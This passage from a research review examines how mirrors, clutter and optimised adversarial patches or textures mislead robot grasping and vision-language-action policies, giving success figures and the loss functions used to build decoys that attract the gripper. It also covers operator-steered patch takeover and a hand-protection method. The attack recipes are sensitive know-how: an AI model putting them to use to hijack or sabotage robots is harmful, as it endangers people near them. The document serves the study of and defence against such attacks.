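These drops are large for every policy except Astra, but an upright mirror is also a physical obstacle. Touching it doesn't necessarily ruin an attempt, since Astra touched the glass in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two, more often than any other policy, yet had the smallest drop.

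To separate the effect of the reflection from that of the obstacle, the researchers repeated the upright-mirror conditions for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with matte panels of the same size in the same places. They then looked at the attempts that succeeded without a mirror and with the panel but failed with the mirror. Between 50% and 88% of those failures, depending on the policy and the number of mirrors, happened without the robot touching either surface. They conclude that collisions alone can't explain the drop in success.

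For WALL-OSS, a matte panel was nearly as bad as a mirror. With one mirror, the policy failed 9 times where it had succeeded with the panel, and succeeded 4 times where it had failed with the panel. The net difference is 5 attempts in 120, or about 4 percentage points out of a total drop of 46. For Awomo-0.5, the difference was 7.5 points out of 45.

Reflections mattered more with two mirrors. WALL-OSS did 19 points worse with the mirrors than with the panels, and Awomo-0.5 did 32.5 points worse, although the panels still account for a good part of each drop. The mirrored tabletop is a cleaner test in one respect, since it changes the table's look without changing its shape. But it has no matching control, such as a tabletop with another unfamiliar finish, so part of the loss could be due to unfamiliarity.

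*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* uses the term "phantom targeting" for a robot that acts on a reflection as if it were the object, and "spatial mislocalization" for one that misjudges where the real object is. It does not report how often either occurred. The best evidence on where the gripper went comes from three grasping tasks on the mirrored tabletop, with 45 attempts per condition for each policy except Astra. An attempt counted as an empty grasp if the gripper closed and rose by at least 2 centimetres with no target between its fingers. For VPP2, empty grasps rose from 0% of attempts on the ordinary table to 95.6% on the mirrored one, while success fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. Empty grasps rose from 24.4% to 40.0% for WALL-OSS and from 8.9% to 17.8% for Awomo-0.5.

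VPP2's result is striking, but an empty grasp shows only that the gripper closed in the wrong place, not that the arm was heading for the reflection. The researchers interpret their own illustrated example as a misjudgment of the real tube's position. Empty grasps also don't explain every drop in success. Awomo-0.5 went from 10 successes in 15 attempts at block stacking to none, while its empty grasps fell from 2 to none.

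A mirror ought to make this distinction easy to measure because the apparent position of a reflection follows from geometry. If the mirror passes through a point $p$ and $n$ is a vector of length one at right angles to its surface, an object at $x$ appears to be at

$$x' = x - 2\big[(x-p)\cdot n\big]\,n$$

A block 10 centimetres in front of the mirror appears 10 centimetres behind it. An arm heading straight for the reflection's apparent position, $x'$, would hit the mirror at a predictable point, which would shift when someone moved the block. An arm that misjudged the real block's position would not be expected to hit the mirror at that point.

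The published analysis covers only how long the contact lasted. It compares pairs of attempts in which the robot failed with two mirrors but succeeded with the panels, and touched the surface both times. In these pairs, WALL-OSS was in contact with the mirrors for 44% of the attempt and with the panels for 24%, while Awomo-0.5 was in contact for 32% and 5%. A robot pushing towards a reflection would produce this result, but the comparison includes only 6 pairs for WALL-OSS and 7 for Awomo-0.5.

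In one experiment, a misleading outline seems to have mattered little. The robot had to push a T-shaped block away from a mirror, starting where the block and its reflection formed one continuous shape in the image. For two of the three shapes, VPP2 failed all five attempts, and covering the join with a matte patch to break up the shape made no difference. When the researchers let the simulated arm pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in all five attempts for each shape, with or without the patch, so the glass had been blocking the arm.

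Telling a policy about the mirror didn't reliably help either, but the only test of this was small and differed from the main trials. The robot had to cover blocks with cups while an extra panel hid them from the main camera, which could see only their reflections. Some attempts used the ordinary instruction, while others added either a one-sentence hint that the visible objects were virtual images or a longer description of the scene. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 failed all 45 of their attempts under the three wordings. WALL-OSS touched a real cup in 20% of attempts with the ordinary instruction, 20% with the hint and none with the longer description. Astra reached a real cup every time but completed the task in 1 of 5 attempts with the ordinary instruction, none with the hint and 1 with the longer description.

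In this test, the robot has to use a reflection to find a hidden object. The task is easier when the real mug is in plain view, but even then a warning might help keep the robot away from the reflection.

Trials on a real arm show a similar loss. In 40 trials per condition, π0.5 succeeded 77.5% of the time without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM, a world action model, succeeded 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. Each policy stacked blocks in 8 of 10 trials on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one. These trials confirm that mirrors reduce success outside simulation, but they scored only task completion, so they don't show whether the arm was reaching for reflections.

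### Clutter

Irrelevant objects on the table are the most ordinary false targets. A direct count of robots going to the wrong object comes from a smaller study than the largest one, *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025). *Distracted Robot* used 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 household objects added around the target. It left out objects that would make the instruction ambiguous, spaced the rest so that the gripper could reach the target, and kept at least half of the target visible.

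Success rates fell for all five VLAs. π0 dropped from 71.1% to 47.0%, CogACT from 74.3% to 48.0%, and SpatialVLA from 58.7% to 24.0%. OpenVLA dropped from 53.3% to 26.2% and Octo from 17.3% to 11.7%, though each was tested on only some of the tasks. The arms also hit something in 59% to 87% of scenes, depending on the policy, so a good deal of the decline may be unrelated to choosing the wrong target.

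Rasouli and colleagues sort the failures by stage: the robot doesn't reach the target, reaches it but doesn't grasp it, or fails after grasping it. The first group includes collisions, cases where the arm passed over the target, and grasps of the wrong object. One robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a can of Spam instead of a can of 7UP. The researchers call this confusion prevalent but don't count it separately. On a real arm running π0, it occurred with as few as one added object.

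They also measured how close the gripper came to the target in each trial where it failed to reach it. In some of π0's failures, the gripper stayed more than half a metre away, which they interpret as a sign that the policy had confused the target with something else. That may be right, but the distance alone doesn't show which other object the arm was approaching, or whether it was approaching one at all.

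Their measure of clutter combines the variation in colour, contrast and edge direction, computed from the robot's view and from above. Success generally fell as the clutter score rose. A checkerboard would probably also raise the score, but in these scenes a higher score usually came with more objects to bump into, so the correlation doesn't isolate the visual effect.

*LIBERO-Plus*, a simulation benchmark, varies the layout of objects and other conditions such as the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and the background. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* cites it as evidence that such changes substantially reduce performance. A lower success rate after a change in layout could again result from the robot being drawn to a wrong object, colliding with something or grasping the right object poorly.

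In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five generalist policies, including π0.5, on picking up a named object with others around it in 1,000 simulated indoor scenes. They classified how attempts ended in a random sample of 200. In cluttered scenes, the policies acted on the wrong object about 30% of the time. The increase in these errors, compared with scenes that had at most one object near the target, accounted for almost all of the drop in success. The success rate with five or more objects nearby was less than half the rate with none.

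This is the best evidence here that something other than the target can redirect a grasp, but the policies were weak to begin with. Even the best, DreamZero, picked up the right object in only 18% of the scenes. The distracting objects also stood close to the target, so an arm that was slightly off course could reach one by accident. Unlike a flat board, they were also solid and graspable.

Labeling each failure can separate a poor reach from a wrong choice of object. *VG-Steer* (2026) did this on a real robot by recording the first event that ended each attempt. In a study that varied the objects' positions, all 31 of the base policy's failures were missed grasps at the right object, which the paper attributes to positions that never occurred in training. In a second study, 11 of 16 failures were grasps of an object that the instruction hadn't named. A success rate alone wouldn't distinguish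 these problems. A checkerboard trial would need one more label, for grasps that close on the flat board, and the board would have to be far enough from the mug that a near miss couldn't land on it.

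## How a false target steers the arm, and why this differs from fooling a classifier

The distance between the mug and the checkerboard also affects the path of the arm, because the policy chooses a new movement after each image. A toy model with invented numbers shows how. Put the mug at 0 cm and the board at 30 cm along a line, and let $x$ be the position of the gripper. At each step the policy heads for a weighted average of the two positions and covers a fraction $\eta$ of the way there:

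$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\big[(1-w)\cdot 0 + w\cdot 30 - x_t\big]$$

The weight $w$ is the board's share of the total pull on the gripper.

### A constant pull

The board stays the same size in a fixed camera's image, so assume its share $w$ stays at 0.2. The policy then always directs the gripper to a point $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ cm from the mug toward the board, and the gripper settles there wherever it starts. If the grasp works only within 2 cm of the mug, the gripper misses and closes on bare table, 24 cm short of the board. An observer would probably take this for a clumsy reach at the mug, although the board caused it. The grasp would succeed only if $w$ were at most 2/30, or about 0.07.

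The bias returns with every new image. With $\eta = 0.1$, the board pushes the gripper only 0.6 cm per step, and the policy corrects a tenth of the existing error per step, so the error settles at $0.6/0.1 = 6$ cm. A single large error is less serious. If something knocks the gripper 10 cm off course and there is no board, the error shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below 2 cm after 16 steps.

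### The tipping point with a wrist camera

As a wrist camera approaches an object, the object's area in the image grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance. Suppose its pull grows the same way. The mug then has a pull of $1/x^2$ and the board a pull of $s/(30-x)^2$, where $s$ is how salient the board is compared with the mug. The policy still heads for the weighted average, so the gripper stays put only where each pull, multiplied by the distance to its source, is equal:

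$$\frac{1}{x^2}\,x = \frac{s}{(30-x)^2}\,(30-x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{30}{1+s}$$

If the two are equally salient, this point is at 15 cm. A board four times as salient as the mug moves it to 6 cm from the mug. Here are some positions for the more salient board:

| Gripper position | Board's share of the pull | Where the policy heads | Where the gripper ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.14 | 4.1 cm | at the mug |
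| 6 cm | 0.20 | 6.0 cm | at 6 cm, until something disturbs it |
| 7 cm | 0.27 | 8.1 cm | at the board |
| 15 cm | 0.80 | 24.0 cm | at the board |

With the fixed camera, the gripper came to rest at 6 cm. With the wrist camera, 6 cm is a tipping point, because whichever item the gripper approaches fills more of the next image and attracts the gripper more strongly. A 2 cm difference in starting position can therefore move the final grasp by 30 cm. The same board could seem harmless in one attempt and draw the gripper to it in the next, so a trial should start the arm from several positions and report the results for each.

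The model leaves out an effect that Lee and colleagues describe, in which flat patterns look thinner at steep angles. Including this effect would move the tipping point towards the board.

### Steady, brief and growing errors

Attacks on diffusion policies suggest that errors in a consistent direction do more harm than varied ones. In simulation, Chen and colleagues changed each pixel of the camera images by at most 3% of its range, computing a new change for every image. On a simple block-lifting task, success fell from 100% to 62% when the attack drove each movement as far as possible from a good one, and to 2% when it drove every movement towards the same fixed one. Errors in different directions probably cancel out in part, though the experiment doesn't isolate this. The fixed-movement attack lost most of its effect when one precomputed change was used for all images. The policy then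 lifted the block in 94% of attempts, compared with 80% under the other attack.

The timing of a visual change also matters. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies in simulation with unoptimised changes to the camera position, image noise, lighting, textures or surrounding objects. Each change came either at the start of an instruction or while the arm was already moving. Late changes reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less than early ones, and most of this difference came from image noise and distracting objects. When Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to their starting state but left the change in place, all ten policies lost this advantage.

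An arm already close to the mug has less of its path left to get wrong. This fits the tipping-point model, in which the more salient board appears too late to redirect the gripper if it is already within 6 cm of the mug. Movements planned before the change can also help. X-VLA carries out 20 movements before it uses a new image, and these accounted for most of its advantage. But a pattern that stays on the table can interfere again. Even when a policy completed the affected instruction, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one if the change remained.

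A policy can correct a brief error only if it can continue from wherever the error left the arm. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested this on a VLA by adding an optimised patch to its camera images and removing it partway through a simulated task. They measured how often the robot still finished, and compared the patch with errors of the same size added directly to the movements. Without either disturbance, the robot completed every episode in the comparison.

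| Source of the error | Finished if it stopped at onset (%) | Finished if it stopped about two seconds later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 77.9 | 36.2 |
| Added errors in one constant direction | 92.2 | 87.0 |
| Added errors in random directions | 97.4 | 89.9 |
| Patch of random pixels | 94.8 | 95.7 |

"Onset" is when the patch first had a sustained effect on the movements. Robots recovered from most of the brief errors, as the toy model predicts, but the model can't explain why the optimised patch did so much more lasting harm than a constant push of the same size. Wu and colleagues don't identify the cause, but the patch may also suppress the policy's corrections. In the toy model, an equal correction soon offsets a constant push and stops the error from growing. If the patch cancelled that correction, the arm would keep drifting into positions that are harder to recover from.

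Imitation doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to correct its errors. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the physical system naturally damps disturbances. An error of 1 mm that grows by 10% per step, for example, exceeds 2 cm after 32 steps. Earlier proofs show that errors grow at most polynomially when actions are discrete choices, such as chess moves.

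Exponential error growth is a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies can avoid it by producing movements in chunks or by using diffusion, and that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent it. Their proof concerns errors left over from training, but a policy that amplifies those would probably also amplify a small error caused by a misleading pattern.

### How much error the task allows

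An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes. A robot's movement has no equivalent threshold, because almost any change to the image shifts the movement slightly, and most shifts are harmless. Even when a policy picks its movements from numbered bins, as OpenVLA does, switching to a neighbouring bin barely changes the movement. The attack's success therefore depends on the physical outcome, which in turn depends on how much precision the task requires.

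The best comparison across tasks comes from Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, a later version of the paper by Patil and colleagues cited earlier. They attacked five ways of learning from demonstrations:

- plain behaviour cloning
- LSTM-GMM, which adds a memory of earlier images and predicts a range of possible movements
- implicit behaviour cloning, which scores many candidate movements and picks the best
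- diffusion policy
- VQ-BeT, which builds movements from a learned set of codes.

For each policy they computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that they added to every image. The pattern could change a pixel's value by at most a sixteenth of its range. The simulated robot had to lift a cube, move a can into a bin, or fit a square nut over a rod. The table gives success rates without and with the attack, each from 150 attempts.

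| Learning method | Cube (%) | Can (%) | Nut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 97 → 7 | 76 → 0 | 50 → 0 |
| LSTM-GMM | 95 → 0 | 90 → 5 | 51 → 0 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76 → 69 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 → 47 | 97 → 0 | 96 → 1 |
| VQ-BeT | 100 → 41 | 97 → 1 | 59 → 2 |

Diffusion policy and VQ-BeT still lifted the cube in over 40% of attempts, though this varied widely between random seeds, but they almost never completed the more precise tasks. Implicit behaviour cloning resisted the attack on the cube task, but its robustness on the other tasks can't be judged because it almost always failed them without an attack. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across tasks. Under their precomputed perturbations, policies trained on demonstrations by skilled operators lifted a block in at least 80% of attempts but fitted the nut in at most 4%.

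Kalra and colleagues attribute the diffusion policy's vulnerability to its use of the same perturbed image in every denoising step. They suggest that implicit behaviour cloning may be more robust because it compares many candidate actions, but they didn't test either explanation. Chen and colleagues locate the weakness in the image encoder, which turns an image into features. Their perturbations changed those features far more than random noise did, although this doesn't rule out further weaknesses in the part of the network that produces movements.

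Time limits also affect what counts as a failure. In every failure that Wu and colleagues observed after removing the patch, the robot ran out of steps with all objects still in the workspace. A longer limit might have turned some of these failures into successes, whereas more time would not correct a classifier's wrong label.

### One decision or many

If an attack makes a classifier mislabel two thirds of the attacked images, the classifier still labels the other third correctly. A robot chooses many movements in a row, so an attack can work even if it often fails on single images. For example, in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) computed four patches against each diffusion policy, one for each direction of movement, and inserted them into the camera feed over a quarter of the image. A person watched the robot and switched between patches with a keyboard.

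In simulated indoor navigation, a patch shifted the planned movement in the intended direction for only 66% to 70% of images, compared with about 50% by chance. The operators still steered the robot to their own target in all 40 attempts, and they succeeded in all 40 attempts on each of three other tasks, including one with a real wheeled robot. When the researchers instead kept one patch in place during a block-pushing task, the robot drifted steadily away from the intended line over 150 steps.

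Much of the steering therefore came from the operator's corrections. A printed sheet can't switch patterns, but a checkerboard that attracts the gripper might not need to. If the arm overshoots the board, the pull reverses and brings it back. A patch that always steers the arm left wouldn't correct an overshoot.

Yin and colleagues also tried to make a patch that would cause the policy to move as it would if its goal were somewhere else. Every attempt failed. In the block-pushing task, the policy moved almost identically wherever they put the goal, so its movements for a different goal were not a useful target for the attack.

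Some moments in a sequence also matter more than others, whereas an ordinary classification test gives every image the same weight. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a policy trained by reinforcement learning to drive in a simulator. They computed one perturbation from images where the choice of action greatly affected the expected reward and another from images where it had little effect, then applied each to all later images. The first reduced the total reward from 571 to 30, and the second reduced it only to 303. In grasping, the critical moments probably include those when the arm commits to one object.

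### Changing views and visible patterns

A robot's movements change its view of a pattern. Pan and colleagues mounted a printed patch in front of a small wheeled robot and tested it from 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded 55% of the time with the patch straight ahead, and 33% to 48% with the patch shifted left, right, up or down. A classifier can also receive photographs from different angles, but its output doesn't affect which photograph comes next. With a wrist camera, a pattern has to work from the first view and then from the views that result from the arm movements it causes.

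Much research on classifiers requires an attack to be invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that this rarely matches a real security threat. They distinguish three kinds of attacker: those whose changes must be undetectable, those who only need an input that looks ordinary, and those who can use any input. A sheet left in a robot's workspace usually only has to avoid looking suspicious, and if nobody is watching, even that may not matter. A checkerboard would pass for an ordinary object in most places, perhaps more easily than a square of coloured noise.

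### Do attacks transfer between policies?

In Kalra and colleagues' study, a perturbation computed against one learning method often harmed another, even though the five methods have different losses and produce movements in different ways. On the can task, the perturbation computed against a diffusion policy reduced plain behaviour cloning's success rate to 1%, compared with 72% under random noise. On the nut task, it reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to zero, compared with 41% under random noise.

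The largest drop on the cube task is weaker evidence, because much of it would have happened with random noise alone. A perturbation computed against implicit behaviour cloning cut LSTM-GMM's success rate from 95% to 11%, but random noise cut it to 41%.

Transfer also depended on which policy the perturbations were computed against. On the nut task, perturbations computed against a diffusion policy left every other method with 22% success or less. The diffusion policy still succeeded 87% to 93% of the time under perturbations computed against the other methods, close to its 96% under random noise. All five methods used the same image encoder design, which may explain some of the transfer, but Kalra and colleagues do not establish the cause.

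A checkerboard could transfer between policies only if they shared some trait, such as sensitivity to contrast. These results make that more plausible, but they come from computed changes spread over the whole image. They don't show that an ordinary pattern in one part of the scene would attract several different policies.

### Is an ordinary checkerboard an adversarial example?

An ordinary checkerboard is arguably just an unfamiliar input, since nobody computes its squares to mislead a policy. Random noise isn't aimed at any policy either, yet it made some of them fail. Calling every such failure adversarial would attribute failures caused by poor training to clever attacks.

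Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. It need not have any special relation to a normal input. A checkerboard beside the mug is therefore adversarial if someone put it there to mislead the robot, but not if someone left it there after a game of chess, even though the gripper would move the same way in both cases.

The distinction between choosing a pattern and optimising one isn't sharp. A person who tries twenty ordinary patterns on a robot and keeps the most harmful one has done a crude optimisation, without needing the policy's parameters.

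Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect and train on examples the method produces. A developer could do this with checkerboards. But an attacker who optimises patterns can compute a new one against the retrained policy, so training on the old patterns may not be enough.

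A checkerboard could be both unfamiliar to the robot and exploitable by an attacker. Its unfamiliarity might explain why the robot fails, but for the safety of a robot in use, it matters more what someone could do with that failure. That depends on whether the effect is repeatable. A board that sometimes makes the robot miss allows only sabotage, which an attacker could achieve more simply by covering the mug. If moving the board reliably moved the grasp, the attacker could choose where the gripper closes.

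## Textures optimised to attract the gripper

Lee and colleagues computed a texture for a mustard bottle that lets an attacker use the bottle as a decoy for their soup-can policy. The gripper usually goes to the bottle instead of the can. This texture is the closest optimised counterpart to the checkerboard because it has to attract the gripper. The bottle is solid, though. The task also ends when the gripper arrives, so the experiments measure reaching, not grasping.

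The policy processes the image from its wrist camera with ResNet18, a small standard image network. Each episode lasts 60 steps.

### A loss that rewards attraction

To compute the texture, Lee and colleagues need a loss that shrinks as the bottle becomes more attractive to the policy. One part of it concerns movement, and penalises outputs that head away from the bottle or leave the gripper far from it. The other part uses a saliency map $S$, which estimates how strongly each pixel influences the policy's output. If $M$ marks the pixels that belong to one object, that object's average saliency is

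$$\frac{\sum (S\odot M)}{\sum M}$$

The attack tries to shift saliency from the can to the bottle. The published maps show it moving part of the way.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues also computed a texture with an untargeted loss, which only pushes the policy off its normal course:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untargeted}} = -\|a-a_{\text{gt}}\|^2+\lambda\,\frac{\sum (S\odot M_{\text{goal}})}{\sum M_{\text{goal}}}$$

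Here $a$ is the policy's movement with the texture in view, $a_{\text{gt}}$ is its movement on a normal image, $M_{\text{goal}}$ marks the can, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the saliency term. No term in this loss specifies movement toward the bottle.

The table compares the two approaches and includes results for using only one part of the targeted loss. Each row is an average over five ranges of starting distance, with 500 episodes in each range.

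| What the loss rewards | Gripper went to the bottle (%) | Gripper failed to reach the can (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption only (untargeted) | 0.04 | 15.2 |
| Saliency on the bottle | 73.8 | 75.6 |
| Movement towards the bottle | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| Both | 80.4 | 81.8 |

The untargeted texture drew the gripper to the bottle in one of 2,500 episodes, and it was also a poor way to make the robot fail. Lee and colleagues explain that when the texture only disturbs the arm, the bottle soon leaves the wrist camera's view and the policy recovers. A texture that attracts the gripper stays in view, so when the camera is on the wrist, attracting the arm works better even for an attacker who only wants the robot to fail.

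The saliency loss alone changed the policy's movements about half as much as the movement loss did (an average shift of 0.23 against 0.42), yet it drew the gripper to the bottle nearly as often. Apparently, a modest bias is enough if it keeps the same direction over many steps. Adding the saliency term to the movement loss improved the attack by only 2.3 percentage points, so the combined attack does not depend on it.

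### Many viewpoints, with coarse detail first

The texture has to work from every angle and distance that the wrist camera passes through. The usual way to achieve this is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues used it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) to make 3D models that photo classifiers mislabel from many viewpoints. As with the random placements of a flat patch, the attacker minimises an average loss, here over random views:

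$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(R(p,v))\big)\big]$$

$R(p,v)$ is a computer-generated image of the scene from view $v$, with texture $p$ on the decoy. Lee and colleagues use a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how each point of the texture affects the image and hence the loss. They can then optimise the texture by gradient descent, as they would the pixels of a flat patch.

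Suppose one texture attracts the policy at full strength from one view in ten and not at all from the others, while a second attracts it at 60% strength from every view. Their average strengths are 0.1 and 0.6, so the optimisation selects the second, although the first would look more effective in a single photograph taken from the view where it works.

Fine detail in a texture disappears when the camera is far away. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 4.1 millimetres of the scene at a distance of 80 centimetres and about 1.3 millimetres at 25 centimetres. A pattern of 2-millimetre dots would be an even blur at 80 centimetres but visible at 25.

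Lee and colleagues therefore optimise the large shapes in the texture first and add the fine detail afterwards. Textures made in this order drew the gripper to the bottle in 80.4% of episodes, compared with 73.7% when they mixed all distances throughout and 67.0% when they reversed the order. In the reversed version, the coarse stage blurred the fine detail already produced.

The attack also worked better when the gripper started further away. The gripper went to the bottle in 61.6% of episodes that started 25 to 36 centimetres away and in 97.4% of those that started 69 to 80 centimetres away. This fits the tipping-point model if the arm was already bound for the can in the closer starts.

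### What flatness costs

Lee and colleagues tested whether the decoy needs to be solid by optimising the top surface of a thin slab with the same renderer and procedure. This comparison is fairer than one with a patch from an older study because only the shape differs. At an angle of 0 degrees, the camera faces the slab's top surface squarely.

| Viewing angle | Flat: went to decoy (%) | Flat: missed can (%) | Solid: went to decoy (%) | Solid: missed can (%) |
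|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| 20–30° | 54.8 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.0 |
| 40–50° | 31.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 60–70° | 15.0 | 48.8 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| 70–90° | 10.6 | 44.2 | 34.2 | 56.6 |

The flat decoy was nearly as attractive as the solid one when seen face-on. As the camera moves away from the face-on view, the flat decoy's visible area shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to 42% at 65 degrees and 17% at 80 degrees, and its attraction also falls. A solid object doesn't disappear from view in this way because some side of it always faces the camera.

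The two columns for the flat decoy diverge at steep angles. In the last row, the decoy still made the policy miss the can in 44.2% of episodes, but only about a quarter of those failures ended at the decoy, compared with nearly all of them face-on. Counting only failures would suggest that the decoy kept a bit more than half its original strength, although it had lost most of its ability to attract the gripper.

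For a flat board on a table, the most favourable case is therefore a camera looking straight down, as in many grasp-quality systems.

### Other networks and a real arm

Lee and colleagues computed the texture on the ResNet18 policy and then tried it on policies with other image networks. The gripper went to the decoy in 79.1% of episodes with the original policy, 71.2% with ResNet34, a deeper network from the same family, 59.7% with VGG16 and 56.7% with Inception-v3. The texture transferred well, but the attacker in this test lacked only knowledge of the network's design. The attack would be harder for someone who knew nothing about the robot's task or training.

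Varied backgrounds and image noise had little effect, but dim light lowered the targeted rate to 67.8%. Decoys shaped like a dog attracted the gripper in 60.0% of episodes, and those shaped like a duck did so in 63.2%. Replacing the single camera with a stereo pair lowered the targeted rate to 63.3%, but the policy still missed the can 78.9% of the time.

The real trials used a Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm, and a camera mounted on its wrist. The decoys were a printed cube and a printed cylinder. Lee and colleagues ran 30 trials for each decoy, using 5 starting poses and 6 arrangements of the objects. They counted a reach when the gripper came within 10 centimetres of an object and was closer to it than to the other object.

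| Robot's real target | Decoy | Went to decoy in simulation (%) | Went to decoy on the real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 71.6 | 60.0 |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 72.8 | 50.0 |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75.4 | 53.3 |

With 30 trials, these figures are rough. The 60% in the first row represents 18 trials and is compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 75%. Still, at least half of the reaches in every row ended at the decoy, even though the texture had not been retrained for the real camera. When someone moved objects during the attempt, the rate fell to 46.7% with the soup can as target and 40.0% with the cube-shaped object. It was slightly lower, at 43.3% and 36.7%, when other objects hid 40% to 70% of the decoy.

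### Raising scores on a grasp-quality map

An attacker can redirect the arm more directly when a system uses a grasp-quality map, because it is enough to raise one region's scores above all the others. *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (Alharthi and Brandão, 2024) applied attack techniques from image classifiers to networks that score grasps, according to *AdvGrasp* (2025), whose own method alters objects to make particular grasps fail. *AdvGrasp* criticises such attacks for dealing only with the network, when forces, torques and friction determine whether a grasp holds. This criticism is fair if the attacker wants the robot to drop things, but it matters less for a decoy, because the arm goes to the highest-scoring region before the fingers touch anything.

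The clearest account of how to raise these scores comes from a safety project, *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025). It addresses the tendency of grasping networks to treat a human hand, or an object right next to it, as a good thing to grasp. The researchers compute a pattern and paste it digitally over the hand's pixels in each camera image, so nobody has to print or wear it.

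The pattern raises the hand's score. Let $Q_p$ be the quality scores inside the pattern and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the scores everywhere else. With the network's parameters fixed, the optimisation minimises, on average over many training images,

$$-\mathrm{mean}(Q_p)+0.1\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_p)+0.5\,\big|\min Q_p-\max Q_{\text{out}}\big|$$

plus a small term that keeps neighbouring pixels similar. The minus sign in front of the mean pushes the scores up, the variance term keeps them even, and the last term pulls the lowest score on the pattern towards the highest score in the rest of the scene.

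This sounds like the opposite of protection. It helps because of an effect that Li and Chong had found in earlier work with another colleague: when an object with a high score comes within about a centimetre of one with a lower score, the network lowers the second object's score further, sometimes to zero on contact. After the pattern has pushed down the scores next to the hand, the software sets the hand's own scores to zero. Invented numbers make the sequence easier to follow:

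| Step | Hand | Cup beside the hand | Box further away | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | the cup |
| Hand set to zero | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | the cup |
| Pattern on the hand | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 | the hand |
| Pattern, then hand set to zero | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | the box |

The third row is the dangerous one because, with the pattern on and the last step missing, the hand would be the best target in the scene. Both steps use an outline of the hand drawn by another network, so a finger that this network misses is neither covered by the pattern nor set to zero. The finger would then depend on the same suppression as the cup.

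Li and colleagues don't establish why a high score lowers the scores next to it. One possible cause is that the training labels are 0 everywhere around a marked grasp, so the network may learn to give low scores to the area right beside a strong grasp. If the effect also holds for printed patterns, a high-scoring checkerboard almost touching a mug would divert the grasp both by scoring high itself and by lowering the mug's score.

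### How well the pattern works

The six networks tested included Morrison and colleagues' depth-only network, which Li and colleagues changed to take colour images instead. On photographs of single objects, 99.4% of the pattern's pixels scored above 0.5 with this network, compared with 27.0% to 97.4% for the others. Patterns computed on cluttered scenes worked better, with at least 90% of pixels above 0.5 for every network, and they mostly kept working on images from other datasets.

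A pattern computed in advance isn't fitted to the shape of the hand it will cover, so the system also adjusts the pixels for every new image. It takes one or more gradient steps that raise the scores inside the hand's outline, and limits the change to 8/255 per pixel. In a test with pairs of objects, this adjustment lowered collisions with the hand from 20 to 12 in 100 grasps, a difference small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

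In the main tests, which were deliberately difficult, a person held a hand within half a centimetre of the highest-scoring object without touching it. In 100 such trials, the unprotected network placed its best grasp away from both the hand and that object 13% of the time. Zeroing the hand alone raised this to 15%, as expected if the neighbouring object is the real problem. The pattern raised it to 88%.

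On a real arm with ten objects on the table, the robot collided with the hand in 62% of grasps without protection, 58% with zeroing and 16% with the pattern. Li and colleagues then tried two ordinary fixes in scenes with 30 objects and more than one hand. The collision rate was 50.7% with the zeroed area widened by 10 pixels, 36.7% with a 15-pixel margin and gradually fading scores, and 13.3% with the pattern. A wider margin would presumably have prevented more collisions, but the researchers ruled it out because it would have put too much of the table off limits.

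Even the best of these rates means 20 collisions in 150 grasps, which is too many for a robot working near people. The method also has a short range. With the hand 2 centimetres from the object, the best grasp moved elsewhere in only 17.4% of trials, rising to 47.6% at 1 centimetre, 81.0% at half a centimetre and 93.3% on contact. An open gripper may need more clearance than these distances provide. The method barely affected ordinary grasping, which succeeded 80.0% of the time with hands in view and 81.3% without.

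The pattern could also redirect an arm that was already moving. In 150 closed-loop trials, a person brought a hand close to the target, took it away and brought it back. In 84% of the trials, the robot turned aside each time the hand approached and returned when it was taken away. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (2026) extends the idea to grasping with both colour and depth data.

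### Patterns that make objects easier to recognise

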